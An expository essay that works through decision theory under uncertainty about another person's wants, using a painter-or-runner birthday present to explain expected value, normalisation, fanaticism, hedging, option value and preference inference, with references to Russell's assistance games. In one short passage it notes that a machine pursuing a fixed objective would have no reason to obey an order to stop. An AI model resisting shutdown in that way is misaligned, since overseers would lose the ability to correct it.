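# Acting for someone whose wants you do not know: expected value and the birthday-present problem

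## Choosing a present for someone whose wants you do not know

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. In most textbook cases, the agent acts for itself, knows what it wants, and is unsure only about facts about the world, such as whether it will rain. Someone buying a birthday present for a friend can know all the facts of that sort and still not know what to buy, because he does not know what she would like. A doctor with an unconscious patient has the same difficulty, with more at stake, and so does anyone ordering dinner for a guest who is running late.

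The *helper* is the person who chooses, and the *recipient* is the person whose wants he is trying to satisfy. The usual advice to someone who is unsure of the facts is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, with likelier outcomes counting for more. A helper who is unsure of the recipient's wants can do the same. Depending on the probabilities and values involved, this can lead him to choose a safe present, find out more before he buys, or let the recipient decide, but it can also lead him to make serious mistakes.

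### The painter and the runner

Suppose the friend is either a painter or a runner, and the helper thinks a painter is somewhat more likely. He can buy a paint set, a pair of running shoes or a book voucher, or bring nothing.

| Option | Value if she is a painter (credence 0.6) | Value if she is a runner (credence 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint set | 10 | −6 | 3.6 |
| Running shoes | −6 | 10 | 0.4 |
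| Book voucher | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No present | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the two middle columns is a *utility function*, a set of numbers that represent how strongly someone prefers each outcome. A painter likes the paint set best and is mildly pleased with the voucher. She would rather get nothing than running shoes, because she would have to thank him for them and find somewhere to keep them.

The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. This table sets zero at the value of no present, so a negative number means a present is worse than none. Doubling every number in both columns, or adding 5 to each, would leave the four options in the same order. The relative sizes of the gaps between numbers do matter. The voucher is worth 4 to a painter and the paint set 10, which means she would be exactly as happy with the voucher as with a 40 per cent chance of the paint set and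 a 60 per cent chance of nothing (0.4 × 10 = 4).

A *credence* is the probability the helper gives to a possibility. His two credences add up to 1 because he has assumed that his friend either paints or runs, but not both. She might do both or neither, and he couldn't tell from the calculation that he had left out the true possibility.

The *expected value* of an option is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its credence:

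- Paint set: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−6) = 6 − 2.4 = 3.6
- Running shoes: 0.6 × (−6) + 0.4 × 10 = −3.6 + 4 = 0.4
- Book voucher: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 4
- No present: 0

So the voucher has a slightly higher expected value than the paint set, although neither a painter nor a runner would rank it first. The penalty for a wrong guess lowers the expected value of the other two presents.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the rule to the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld, who proposed weighing the value of each possible outcome by its probability. In the next century, the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli measured value by an inner quantity he called utility instead of by money. This matters for presents because the paint set and the shoes may cost the same but differ in utility to the person who receives them. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann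 and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can treat the agent as having a utility function and maximising its expected value. One of these axioms is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

By that theorem, a recipient with orderly preferences has a utility function, but the helper must still guess which one. Her preferences may also not be orderly. *Value uncertainty*, an online essay that sorts problems of this kind, suggests that people probably have no neat and lasting set of values from which anyone could build a utility function, and that a helper can at most look for the nearest thing to one. Using the table means assuming that the friend's wants are neat enough to write down.

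### Facts, wants and right and wrong

The helper may be uncertain about facts, such as whether the shop has the paint set, and this uncertainty goes into the sum like any other. If his credence that the set is in stock is 0.9, and he will come home with nothing if it is not, the trip is worth 0.9 × 3.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.24. He could find out by phoning the shop.

Phoning the shop won't tell him whether his friend paints. This is *value uncertainty*, uncertainty about which utility function is the right one to serve, and here the function is hers. Whether she paints is also a fact, but the shop's stock determines which outcome he gets, while her wants determine how good that outcome is. People who are careful about the first can neglect the second. Russell describes how AI researchers in the 1980s began to account for uncertainty about the state of the world and the effects of actions, but still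 assumed that the objective was perfectly known. That assumption may be adequate for puzzles and games, but it is plainly inadequate for recommending a medical treatment, since nobody can list in advance what the patient, her family and her insurer each prefer.

"What she wants" can mean several things. *Value uncertainty* separates what a person values now from what she would value if she knew more, what she will value later, and what some idealised version of her would value. In one of its examples, a man refuses refried beans because they look like sewage, but would change his mind if he ate them. The table is about what the friend wants now, so neither column fits a friend who has never painted but would love it if she tried.

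People can be just as unsure about what they themselves want. The helper buying a paint set may wonder whether he would enjoy painting, which he has never tried, and be unable to tell by introspection. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies how robots and people interact at Stanford University, gives another example in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). People asked what they want from a self-driving car will say that it should avoid collisions, but a car built only for that drives too slowly for them, which shows that they had other preferences they had not thought to mention.

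The helper may also doubt what is morally right. Suppose a painter longs for sable brushes, which are made from weasel fur. The helper could be certain that she would love them and that the shop has them, and still wonder whether he ought to buy them. This doubt presupposes that there are moral facts, which many people deny. One aim of *Value uncertainty* is to show that people who deny this still face the practical problem, because they can be unsure what they, or the people they care about, value.

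A helper could aim at what is right instead of what the recipient wants. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Robert Wiblin asked Russell why we shouldn't build a machine that aims at the moral truth, is unsure what that truth is, and does philosophy to find out. Russell replied that he does not believe in an objective moral truth. If there were one, he said, it would have to hold for every species on every planet, and there is little reason to expect human benefit to weigh much in it. Wiblin granted that this explains why nobody will build such a machine, but thought that if the moral truth exists, then almost by definition one ought to follow it. He seems to be right that Russell gave a reason to dislike the result but did not show it to be wrong. For presents like paint sets and running shoes, what the recipient wants and what is right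 rarely differ, and the table is based on the recipient's wants.

### Why a birthday present

The helper in this story cares only whether the recipient is pleased. This is a simplification, since real givers also care about the price and about looking thoughtful. But it removes the conflict of interest that complicates most cases of acting for someone else. An estate agent on commission, for example, may know which house the client wants and still steer her towards another. The helper has no such motive, so any mistake he makes comes from not knowing what the recipient wants.

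A giver who doesn't know what someone wants can ask her, but then the present is no longer a surprise. Whether he should ask depends on how much he would gain from the answer. He can't count on finding out afterwards, because a polite recipient may say she loves a pair of running shoes she will never wear, and a giver who believes her will buy her another pair next year. Requests are not fully reliable either. Russell told the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, that people's requests are "evidence for what we really want" but are not "ground truth".

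An economist might ask why the helper does not just give cash. *Gifts Which Money Cannot Buy*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the recipient usually knows what she wants better than the giver does, so two friends who exchange $20 presents will probably each get something they want less than what they would have bought themselves. According to the post, the ceremony makes up for this loss. *Some amateur utility theory about gift-giving* (2022), a blog post, starts from the case for cash, which the recipient can turn into whatever she values most. Its author had found this a convenient excuse for lazy presents but later grew less keen on it, partly because nobody truly knows their own utility function.

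If that is so, a helper can sometimes do better than the recipient would have done alone. In the discussion around *Gifts Which Money Cannot Buy*, one giver's successes include a good insulated cup and a remote control for a house alarm, both useful things the recipient had not thought of. Another giver reports good results from cash with a handwritten letter and a suggestion for what to buy, in a sample of four. This is not strong evidence, but it is enough to make the economist's premise a rule of thumb with exceptions. It also explains why the book voucher is not automatically the best choice in the table. The voucher is a restricted form of cash, and its value of 4 is well under half that of a present that suits the recipient.

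The painter and the runner are an illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Similar everyday cases appear in writing about machines. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell points to the frequent-flyer programme that asks a passenger whether she prefers a window or an aisle seat, which it would not need to ask if it already had her preferences on file. The Future of Life Institute describes a household robot whose only purpose is to make a person happy but which does not know what she wants. It watches her morning routine, works out that coffee is important to her, and starts making it unasked. The airline's problem is easier than the giver's because asking takes almost no effort and the passenger has no reason to be polite about where she would like to sit.

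### Russell's three principles

Russell is also the source of the best-known proposal for building machines that face this problem. In his book *Human Compatible*, from 2019, he set out three principles, which come to this:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

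Under the first principle, the machine exists to help people and has no interests of its own. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell contrasts this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one of which requires a robot to protect its own existence. He thinks that law is redundant, since a machine that exists to be useful will keep itself in working order whenever that is useful to people. People also prefer not to become helpless, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to do things for them, such as tying their shoelaces. Wiblin found this a little patronising. Russell agreed that parent and child is the wrong model for the relationship, and said he knew of no right one in nature or in human society.

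Russell says the second principle is less a principle than a statement of fact, because preferences are in people and not in machines. But it is where he departs from what he calls the standard model, in which designers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. A machine built that way has no reason to obey an order to stop unless stopping serves the objective. If the machine is instead unsure of the objective, it can treat the order as evidence about what the objective is. Russell and his colleagues had already formalized this idea in 2017 in a small model called the off-switch game.

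Russell's third principle uses "behaviour" broadly, to include choices, commands, requests, permissions, inaction and even the objects and institutions that people have made. It must also include the polite thank-you for the running shoes, so the principle identifies the evidence a machine should use but leaves open how the machine should interpret it.

When Russell gave the interview, little of this had reached working systems. He had just finished a new edition of his textbook on artificial intelligence, and he admitted that although its opening chapters recommend the new model, all the technical material after them still belonged to the old one. He could name researchers, including Sadigh, who were building machines that learn what a person wants. Most of them worked in robotics, where a robot that shares a room with people has to work out what they are doing, if only to keep out of their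 way.

The formal version of the proposal, which Russell calls an assistance game, is much like the birthday table. The person knows her own utility function, but the machine starts with only a probability for each function she might have, as the helper starts with 0.6 and 0.4, and revises those probabilities as the two interact.

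## Weighing several possible sets of wants

The birthday table pairs each present with a single outcome, but the rule behind it also covers actions whose outcomes are uncertain. The helper lists the utility functions his friend might have, u(1), u(2) and so on, and gives each one a credence, p(i). He then chooses the action a that maximises

Σᵢ p(i) × E[u(i) | a]

Here E[u(i) | a] is the expected value of the action if u(i) is her utility function, and Σᵢ means adding up the results for all the candidates. In the earlier example of the trip to the shop, his credence that the paint set is in stock is 0.9. The trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 if she is a painter and 0.9 × (−6) = −5.4 if she is a runner. Multiplying these by 0.6 and 0.4 and adding gives 3.24, the same answer he got by valuing the paint set first and then allowing for the chance that it is out of stock.

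### Her wants as an unknown fact

For games whose players don't know each other's aims, the economist John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, found a way to give probabilities to what each player wants. In one of his examples, two firms compete on price and neither owner knows the other's costs. Each owner's best price depends on what he believes about the other's costs, on what he thinks the other believes about his, and so on without end.

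Harsanyi cut this regress short by supposing that each player is drawn at random from a population of possible "types" before the game begins. A player's type determines both what she wants and what she believes. Everyone knows the odds of the draw, but each player sees only her own type, so she can assign probabilities to what the other player wants without knowing it.

In the birthday case, it is as if the friend had been drawn at random from a crowd of 60 per cent painters and 40 per cent runners, and only she knew which she was. The helper's uncertainty about what she values becomes uncertainty about the draw. He can handle it the same way he handles uncertainty about what the shop has in stock, though he still needs a basis for the 0.6 probability that she is a painter.

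The helper can divide the types as finely as he likes. Harsanyi points out that a player may know the order of someone's preferences without knowing their strength. The helper may be sure that a runner would prefer the shoes to the voucher but not know by how much. He can then divide runners into mild and keen ones and give each type a credence.

### When nothing more can be learned

Suppose the helper is posting the present to a friend who has moved abroad, and he will never hear from her again. He then needs only the expected values in the last column of the birthday table. Together they form the *averaged utility function*, which is the average of the candidate utility functions weighted by his credence in each.

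A second helper, who is certain that the friend's utility function is exactly this one, would make the same choice in every situation, because an expected value is a sum and the order of adding doesn't matter. As long as her hobby doesn't affect what the shop stocks, the first helper can average over her types and then over the shop's stock, or the other way round. Both helpers would be indifferent between the paint set and a 90 per cent chance of the voucher, since 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, although neither a painter nor a runner would be.

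In the Arbital article *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky describes an agent whose utility function depends on how a fair coin landed inside a sealed box, which explosives then destroyed along with the coin. If the agent thinks it can never learn the result, it will act from then on as if it were certain of one utility function, the average of the two candidates. Yudkowsky contrasts this with an agent for whom eating cake is worth 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if he did not. That agent has a reason to read history, because evidence about the shooting still exists.

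He concludes that value uncertainty functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. This seems right as a claim about conduct, although the two helpers would still give different answers if asked what the friend is like. It also fits Harsanyi's method, which replaces whatever no player knows with its expected value but keeps whatever one player knows and the others don't, because that player's behaviour may depend on it.

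### The missing unit

The rule adds a number from the painter's column to one from the runner's, and it isn't obvious that the helper can justify doing this. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) study the same difficulty for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. They use *choiceworthiness* to mean the strength of the reasons a theory gives for an option, and by default they advise maximising expected choiceworthiness. This is the formula above with moral theories in place of the recipient's possible utility functions.

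Each column's zero and unit are arbitrary, so the helper may change the runner's without changing the painter's. Adding 5 to the runner's column raises every option's expected value by 0.4 × 5 = 2, which doesn't change their ranking. Changing the unit does cause a problem, as multiplying the runner's numbers by 10 shows.

| Option | Painter (credence 0.6) | Runner, times 10 (credence 0.4) | Expected value |
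|---|---|---|---|
| Paint set | 10 | −60 | −18 |
| Running shoes | −6 | 100 | 36.4 |
| Book voucher | 4 | 40 | 18.4 |
| No present | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This runner is still as happy with the voucher as with a 40 per cent chance of the shoes. Neither candidate's preferences have changed, yet the best choice has gone from the voucher to the shoes. Any factor above 2.5 would have the same effect, not just 10. The voucher is best only if the factor is between 0.9 and 2.5, and below 0.9 the paint set is best. So the voucher's narrow lead in the original table depends on assuming that one point means about as much pleasure to a runner as to a painter.

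An obvious remedy is to find something both candidates value equally and use it as a shared unit. The original table in effect does this by giving the voucher a value of 4 in both columns. MacAskill and colleagues show how this can fail for moral theories. Utilitarians count everyone's wellbeing equally, while prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who are worse off, for instance by taking the square root of the years each person lives. Both agree that saving two people with equal lifespans is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving the second person seems to be a shared unit.

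Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. If both are sixteen, saving the second is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to a utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to a prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. But this exchange rate depends on the patients' age. If both are sixty-four, the utilitarian figure is still 9 but the prioritarian figure drops to about a half, so the rate nearly doubles.

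### Putting the candidates on one scale

If there is no natural unit, the helper can impose one. *Range normalisation*, which the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed for moral theories, rescales the columns so that each has the same gap between its best and worst options. *Variance normalisation* rescales them to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance of the numbers from their mean. In the original table both columns run from −6 to 10 and have a variance of 34, so either method undoes the multiplication by 10 and makes the voucher the best choice again.

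The two methods agree here because the columns contain the same four numbers in a different order. They can disagree badly when one candidate rates nearly every option at one extreme or the other. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie has 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible act saves ten billion lives and the worst forces ten billion people to live in agony. If she equalises the ranges over all possible decisions, telling a lie becomes as bad as the agony of ten billion people. She then mustn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her credence in the absolute theory is only 0.000001 per cent. Equalising the variances scales the absolute theory down more, because a theory with only two levels has a large variance for its range.

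Both methods assume that candidates with equal credence should have equal influence. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli object that range normalisation is an arbitrary way to achieve this. One could as easily equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. MacAskill and colleagues accept the objection but think it does not apply to variance normalisation. A utility function that ranks all options equal has no influence on the choice, and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far a function is from ranking them equal.

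That is a reasonable answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but normalising also makes the choice depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the shop also sells a box of cigars, which is worth 0 to a painter and −22 to a runner. The helper would never buy the cigars, but adding them to the list widens the runner's range to 32, against the painter's 16. Range normalisation therefore halves the runner's numbers, and the helper switches from the voucher to the paint set, which now wins by 4.8 to 3.2. Variance normalisation multiplies the runner's numbers by about 0.48, and the paint set still wins.

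MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge this kind of inconsistency. The helper could avoid it by normalising over every conceivable present, but he could hardly work out the variance across them all. They tentatively prefer to normalise over only the options at hand. Variance can also depend on whether the helper counts red shoes and blue shoes as one option or two. To handle this, MacAskill and colleagues give every option a size, so that red shoes and blue shoes together have the same size as the single option "shoes".

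Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, makes the more basic objection that normalising removes real differences in what is at stake. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's view that we must give a great deal to people in desperate need and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion whose main teaching is to take it easy. She should surely spend much more on the needy than on bowling, but normalising gives the two views equal influence.

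The helper could also stop comparing candidates and buy what the most likely one wants most. Applied to moral theories, this policy is called My Favourite Theory. Gustafsson once defended it but argues against it in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), and his argument also applies to presents. Suppose the helper thinks the recipient is equally likely to be a painter or a runner, but expects a hint that will raise the probability of one to 0.6. He will then choose between a specialised present, worth 5 if the hint is right and 1 if it is wrong, and a safe one worth 4 to either. If he follows My Favourite Theory, he always buys the specialised present, so a painter can expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and so can a runner. Both would do better if he planned to buy the safe present whatever the hint. This calculation doesn't compare a painter's points with a runner's, so it counts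 against the policy even for someone who thinks they can't be compared. Gustafsson holds that variance normalisation can lead to plans with the same defect.

### Two guesses about one friend

Most of this literature is about moral theories, and the helper's problem is easier in some ways. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes two difficulties in comparing theories. The Reference Problem is that different theories may measure different kinds of thing, such as welfare and respect for rights. The Scale Problem is that even theories that measure the same kind of thing have no fixed unit. A helper with two guesses about one friend avoids the Reference Problem, because both guesses are about how much the friend would like the present.

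They don't entirely avoid the Scale Problem. The helper could not learn from a complete list of a runner's preferences how her delight in shoes compares with a painter's delight in paint. But he has also seen how the recipient behaves when she is thrilled and when she is merely pleased, and her temperament is probably much the same whichever hobby she has. He can also compare the columns using things her hobby shouldn't affect, such as an evening off work or a good dinner. If the evening and the dinner gave different exchange rates between the columns, he would learn that her hobby does affect how she values at least one of them.

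He also has little reason to give the painter and the runner equal influence. If he were buying one present for two people to share, he might owe them equal consideration, and he would face the old problem in economics of comparing the strength of different people's preferences. But the painter and the runner are two possible versions of one friend, and only one of them exists. Sepielli makes a similar point about moral theories, which nobody can treat unfairly. If the helper has good evidence that his friend would be overjoyed as a runner and only mildly pleased as a painter, normalising would mean ignoring that evidence.

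Makins's own solution for moral theories is to have the agent ask how much he would want an option, supposing a theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. All the numbers then measure one person's desires. The philosopher Richard Bradley has argued that comparing desires under different suppositions is confused, because a supposition is a standpoint from which one judges, not part of what one judges. Makins replies with Bradley's own example of wanting to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains. The reply is convincing, since people make comparisons like this whenever they plan a weekend. But Makins's solution is less useful to the helper. He wants his friend to be pleased, so how much he wants to give her the shoes, supposing she runs, depends on how pleased she would be, which is what he was trying to work out.

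So the problem of scale is milder for two guesses about one person, but it remains. The helper can treat the strength of her feelings as another unknown about her type. Suppose he thinks that, if she runs, she may feel ten times as strongly about presents as the original table assumes. If he puts the chance of this above one in six, the shoes have a higher expected value than the voucher.

### The ukulele

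A much smaller chance can determine the choice if the value is large enough. Suppose the helper has a credence of 0.001 that a ukulele is worth 100,000 to his friend. This adds 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 to the ukulele's expected value. Even if it is worth −6 to her otherwise, the total is about 94, far more than for any other present. He would buy the ukulele while being 99.9 per cent sure that she would rather have nothing, and he would do the same with a credence of just over one in ten thousand.

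Philosophers call this *swamping* or *fanaticism*. Makins observes that it happens because the rule takes account of how much is at stake, which is also what makes the rule attractive. For example, it is reasonable for a driver to wear a seatbelt even though she will probably not crash.

The best-known remedy is to limit how much any outcome can count. Baker tries the function 100 × tanh(x/100), which barely changes small numbers and levels off at 100. It turns the painter's 10 into 9.97 and the ukulele's 100,000 into 100. The remote possibility then adds only 0.1, and the voucher wins again. But large differences near the limit disappear. If one present is worth 100,000 to a candidate with credence 0.49 and another is worth 10,000 to a candidate with credence 0.51, and each is worth 0 to the other candidate, both large numbers become 100. The helper picks the second present, although the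 first has far more at stake. Baker adds that someone who takes uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to impose a limit, and there is no agreed way to weigh rules with a limit against rules without one.

A limit is easier to defend for presents than for morality. Baker thinks that moral value has no upper limit mainly because one can always help another person, who matters as much as the last. The helper is buying for only one friend, and there is presumably a limit to how much any present could please her. But only a fairly low limit would stop him from buying the ukulele, and 100,000 would be too high.

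He might instead ignore any possibility with a credence below some threshold, such as 0.002. That would rule out the ukulele, but he would also ignore a 0.001 chance that a box of nut chocolates would kill her. A gentler method, based on the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, shrinks small probabilities without removing them. If he squares the ukulele's 0.001, it adds only 0.1, but if the ukulele might be worth 100 million, it adds 100 again. Baker argues that a large enough value can offset any weighting that never reaches zero, and that weightings that do reach zero have other faults, such as allowing circular preferences.

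Another proposal is to ignore any possibility the helper knows to be false, even if he can't reduce his credence in it to zero. Baker doubts that this will work for moral theories, because nobody knows that every high-stakes theory is false. Any theory has an *amplification*, which ranks everything the same way but multiplies all the stakes, and it is hard to find evidence against one that isn't also evidence against the other. Similarly, a runner whose feelings were all a thousand times stronger would make exactly the same choices as an ordinary runner. But the helper knows a good deal about how happy people can be, so he can probably rule out such a runner.

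One could also accept the result. Baker thinks this has a very serious drawback, because anyone who did so would have to spend their time investigating ever stranger theories with ever higher stakes. The helper would have to keep considering unlikely wants, such as his friend's secret longing for a harpsichord or a falcon. If he gave any credence to infinite values, they would determine every choice, and if an option might be either infinitely good or infinitely bad, it would have no expected value.

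For a birthday present, it seems best to start by questioning the value of 100,000 assigned to the ukulele. If the ukulele is worth that much to the friend and a voucher is worth 4, she would swap the voucher for any chance of the ukulele better than one in 25,000. The helper has never met anyone like that, so his credence that she is like that should be far below 0.001. This deals with the ukulele as described but not with the general problem, because a credence of one in a billion that a present is worth a trillion still adds 1,000 to its expected value. To rule out every such case, he has to believe either that there is a limit to how much a present can please someone, or that his credences fall faster than the values rise.

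## When the cautious choice has the highest expected value

The voucher has the highest expected value in the birthday table, although the helper can be certain that it isn't what his friend wants most. The best gift is the paint set if she paints and the shoes if she runs. Philosophers call a choice with this structure a *Jackson case*, after Frank Jackson, who described one in 1991.

In Jackson's example, Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a cure the value 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of 0, compared with 90 for drug A. Jill therefore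 ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two drugs would be better.

She should not simply do whatever is most likely to turn out best, because that rule would exclude drug A, which has no chance of turning out best. For the same reason, a helper should not buy the paint set just because his friend is more likely to be a painter.

Field gives three conditions for a Jackson case in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*: the agent ought to choose an option that isn't the best, she knows it isn't the best, and choosing anything else would be unacceptably reckless. The birthday present fits the last condition only loosely, since nobody would call a man reckless for choosing an option with an expected value of 3.6 over one with an expected value of 4. But the voucher, like drug A, is a *hedge*, an option that is best under no candidate utility function but acceptable under all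 of them.

Field is replying to the philosophers Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, who accept that Jill should play it safe but deny that people should do the same when they are unsure about morality. The helper doesn't need to take a side, because he is unsure about a fact, namely what his friend likes.

People also use "hedging" to mean dividing money between the possibilities, which can go badly wrong. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find it attractive for a donor torn between two moral theories to split her money between the charities those theories favour, in proportion to her credence in each theory. This works when funding one charity doesn't hinder the other. But they also describe a flooding mine in which 100 miners are all in one of two shafts, with even odds. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong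 one drowns everyone, and if neither is blocked, ten miners die. Blocking one shaft therefore saves 50 miners on average, while blocking neither saves 90. Someone who divides resources only between the options that might be best will never choose to block neither. In another version, with animals in both shafts, partly blocking each shaft kills them all. Similarly, a helper who spent 60 per cent of his budget on paint and 40 per cent on running shoes might not have enough for either a full paint set or a pair of shoes.

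### How sure he would have to be

Let p be the helper's credence that his friend is a painter. The expected value of the paint set is then

10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6

The paint set's expected value equals the voucher's 4 when p = 0.625, so at 0.6 the voucher is only slightly better, and a smear of paint on her sleeve might be enough to change his mind. The shoes become better than the voucher when p falls below 0.375. Between those two credences the voucher is best, and its advantage is largest at 0.5, where the paint set and the shoes are worth 2 each.

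How sure a helper must be before taking the risk depends on the stakes. With the encyclopedia's numbers, Jill should prescribe drug B only if she is at least 95 per cent sure that it is the cure, since its expected value, 200p − 100, equals the safer drug's 90 when p = 0.95. A helper who is 90 per cent sure of his friend's hobby should buy the specialised present, but a doctor who is 90 per cent sure of drug B should still prescribe the safer drug.

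Whether an agent who is unsure what someone wants will be cautious depends partly on how bad a wrong guess would be. Suppose a wrong present is worth 2 instead of −6, because a painter would be mildly pleased with running shoes and a runner with paint. The paint set is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. The shoes are worth 5.2, so even the less likely guess beats the voucher. The helper should buy the paint set, even though he knows no more about his friend than before.

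No credence would now make the voucher the best choice. At even odds, each specialised present is worth 6, halfway between the values of a right guess and a wrong one, and at any other odds one of them is worth more. A hedge is worth buying only if it is worth more than this halfway value. In the original table the halfway value is 2, and the voucher is worth comfortably more.

Large losses also don't favour caution unless there is an acceptable option to fall back on. If the shop has run out of vouchers, the helper must choose between the specialised presents and nothing. The paint set then has an expected value of 3.6, compared with 0 for nothing, even though a wrong present is still worth −6. Buying nothing would be better only if a wrong present were worth less than −15.

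### The gift receipt

So far the helper has had to live with his mistake, or rather his friend has. Suppose the shop gives him a gift receipt, and a runner who gets the paint set can exchange it for something worth 7 to her, after allowing for the trip to the shop. The paint set is now worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8

This is more than twice the value of the voucher. The paint set is also safer, since its worst outcome is now 7.

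The receipt adds 5.2 to the paint set's expected value, which is the 0.4 chance that she runs multiplied by the 13 points between −6 and 7. This is *option value*, the value of being able to make or change a decision later, when someone knows more. The helper doesn't have to learn anything himself, because his friend already knows whether she runs and the receipt lets her act on it.

The receipt helps only if it is still valid when she opens the present and she is willing to use it. A polite friend may keep the paint set in a cupboard instead. If a runner would exchange the paint set with probability q, its expected value is 3.6 + 5.2q, which is above 4 as long as q is more than one in thirteen. So the receipt should change his mind even if she will probably never use it.

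Option value also counts against steps that can't be undone. Suppose the shop offers to engrave her name on the paint box, which would add one point if she is a painter but rule out an exchange. The engraved set is worth 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × (−6) = 4.2. That is better than the voucher, but 4.6 points worse than the same set with a receipt. A helper who has the receipt can be bold in choosing a present, but should be very reluctant to have it engraved.

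### Leaving things as they are

Doing nothing can seem like the most cautious choice, and *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives a good reason for this. The recipient has usually been arranging her surroundings since long before the helper arrives, so they already reflect what she wants, and a change is more likely to make them worse than better. A helper who reorganises his friend's kitchen as a surprise will probably undo something she had a reason for.

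In the main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. For each set of wants she might have, the robot works out how likely the room would be to look as it does now. If she didn't care about the vase, she could easily have broken it by now. It is intact, so she probably does care, and the robot walks round it.

Robots that avoid making changes spared this vase too, but they did badly in other tests. In one, Alice has a toy train that stops if it goes too long without a new battery. Because the train was running and one of her two batteries was gone, the robot that reasoned from the state of the room concluded that she wanted the train to run. It picked up the remaining battery and stayed at the door except to put the battery in the train. The robots that avoided changes treated moving the battery as a harmful side effect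 and let the train stop. In another test, a robot that tried to keep everything unchanged immediately broke a moving train to keep it in the same place.

So the argument supports studying the recipient's surroundings more than it supports doing nothing. It also fails for anything she has had no occasion to affect. When Shah and colleagues moved the vase away from any route Alice would sensibly have taken, their robot gave it a value near zero and walked over it, whereas the robots that avoided changes went around it. This result depended on the robot knowing where Alice had started, because otherwise it would have considered routes on which she might have broken the vase. Similarly, a friend who owns no paints may dislike painting or may never have thought to try it, and her flat would look the same either way.

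The helper also has to know what would have happened if his friend had done nothing. Shah and colleagues gave their robot complete knowledge of how its small world worked, because otherwise it couldn't have told what Alice had done from what had happened by itself. A helper who did not know that dust settles on its own might conclude that his friend wanted it there. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues had the robot learn a model of how things came about instead. In a physics simulator, their method could reproduce a specific skill from a single state of an expert performance.

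Even where the argument holds, doing nothing has a downside. Ten miners drown if nobody blocks a shaft. In the birthday table, bringing nothing is worth 4 points less than the voucher whether the friend paints or runs, so it is never the right cautious choice.

### Rules that build caution in

A helper could choose cautiously whatever the expected values are. The simplest way is *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome is −6 each for the paint set and the shoes, 0 for no present and 4 for the voucher, so he buys the voucher.

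A helper using *minimax regret* chooses the option whose largest regret across the candidates is smallest. An option's regret for a candidate is the gap between its value and the value of the best option for that candidate.

| Option | Regret if she is a painter | Regret if she is a runner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint set | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Running shoes | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Book voucher | 6 | 6 | 6 |
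| No present | 10 | 10 | 10 |

He buys the voucher again. The two rules lead to different choices if a runner would value the shoes at 30. The voucher's largest regret is then 26, because he might miss the chance to delight her, while the shoes' largest regret is 16, the lowest of any option. A helper who follows maximin still buys the voucher, because he ignores how good the best outcomes are.

Neither rule uses the helper's credences, and this is hard to defend when he has good ones. If he is 99 per cent sure that his friend paints, the paint set has an expected value of 9.9 − 0.06 = 9.84, but under both rules he should still buy the voucher. He would give up 6 points in 99 cases out of 100 to gain 10 in the remaining one.

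Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends a more moderate kind of caution. In her theory, an agent starts from the worst outcome, the least he can get, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on the improvement's probability, and a cautious agent might use that probability squared, as in the ukulele example. The paint set then scores −6 + 0.6² × 16 = −0.24, slightly worse than no present. It beats the voucher only when the helper's credence is above about 0.79. At 0.99 it scores 9.68 and easily beats the voucher, which is a clear improvement on maximin.

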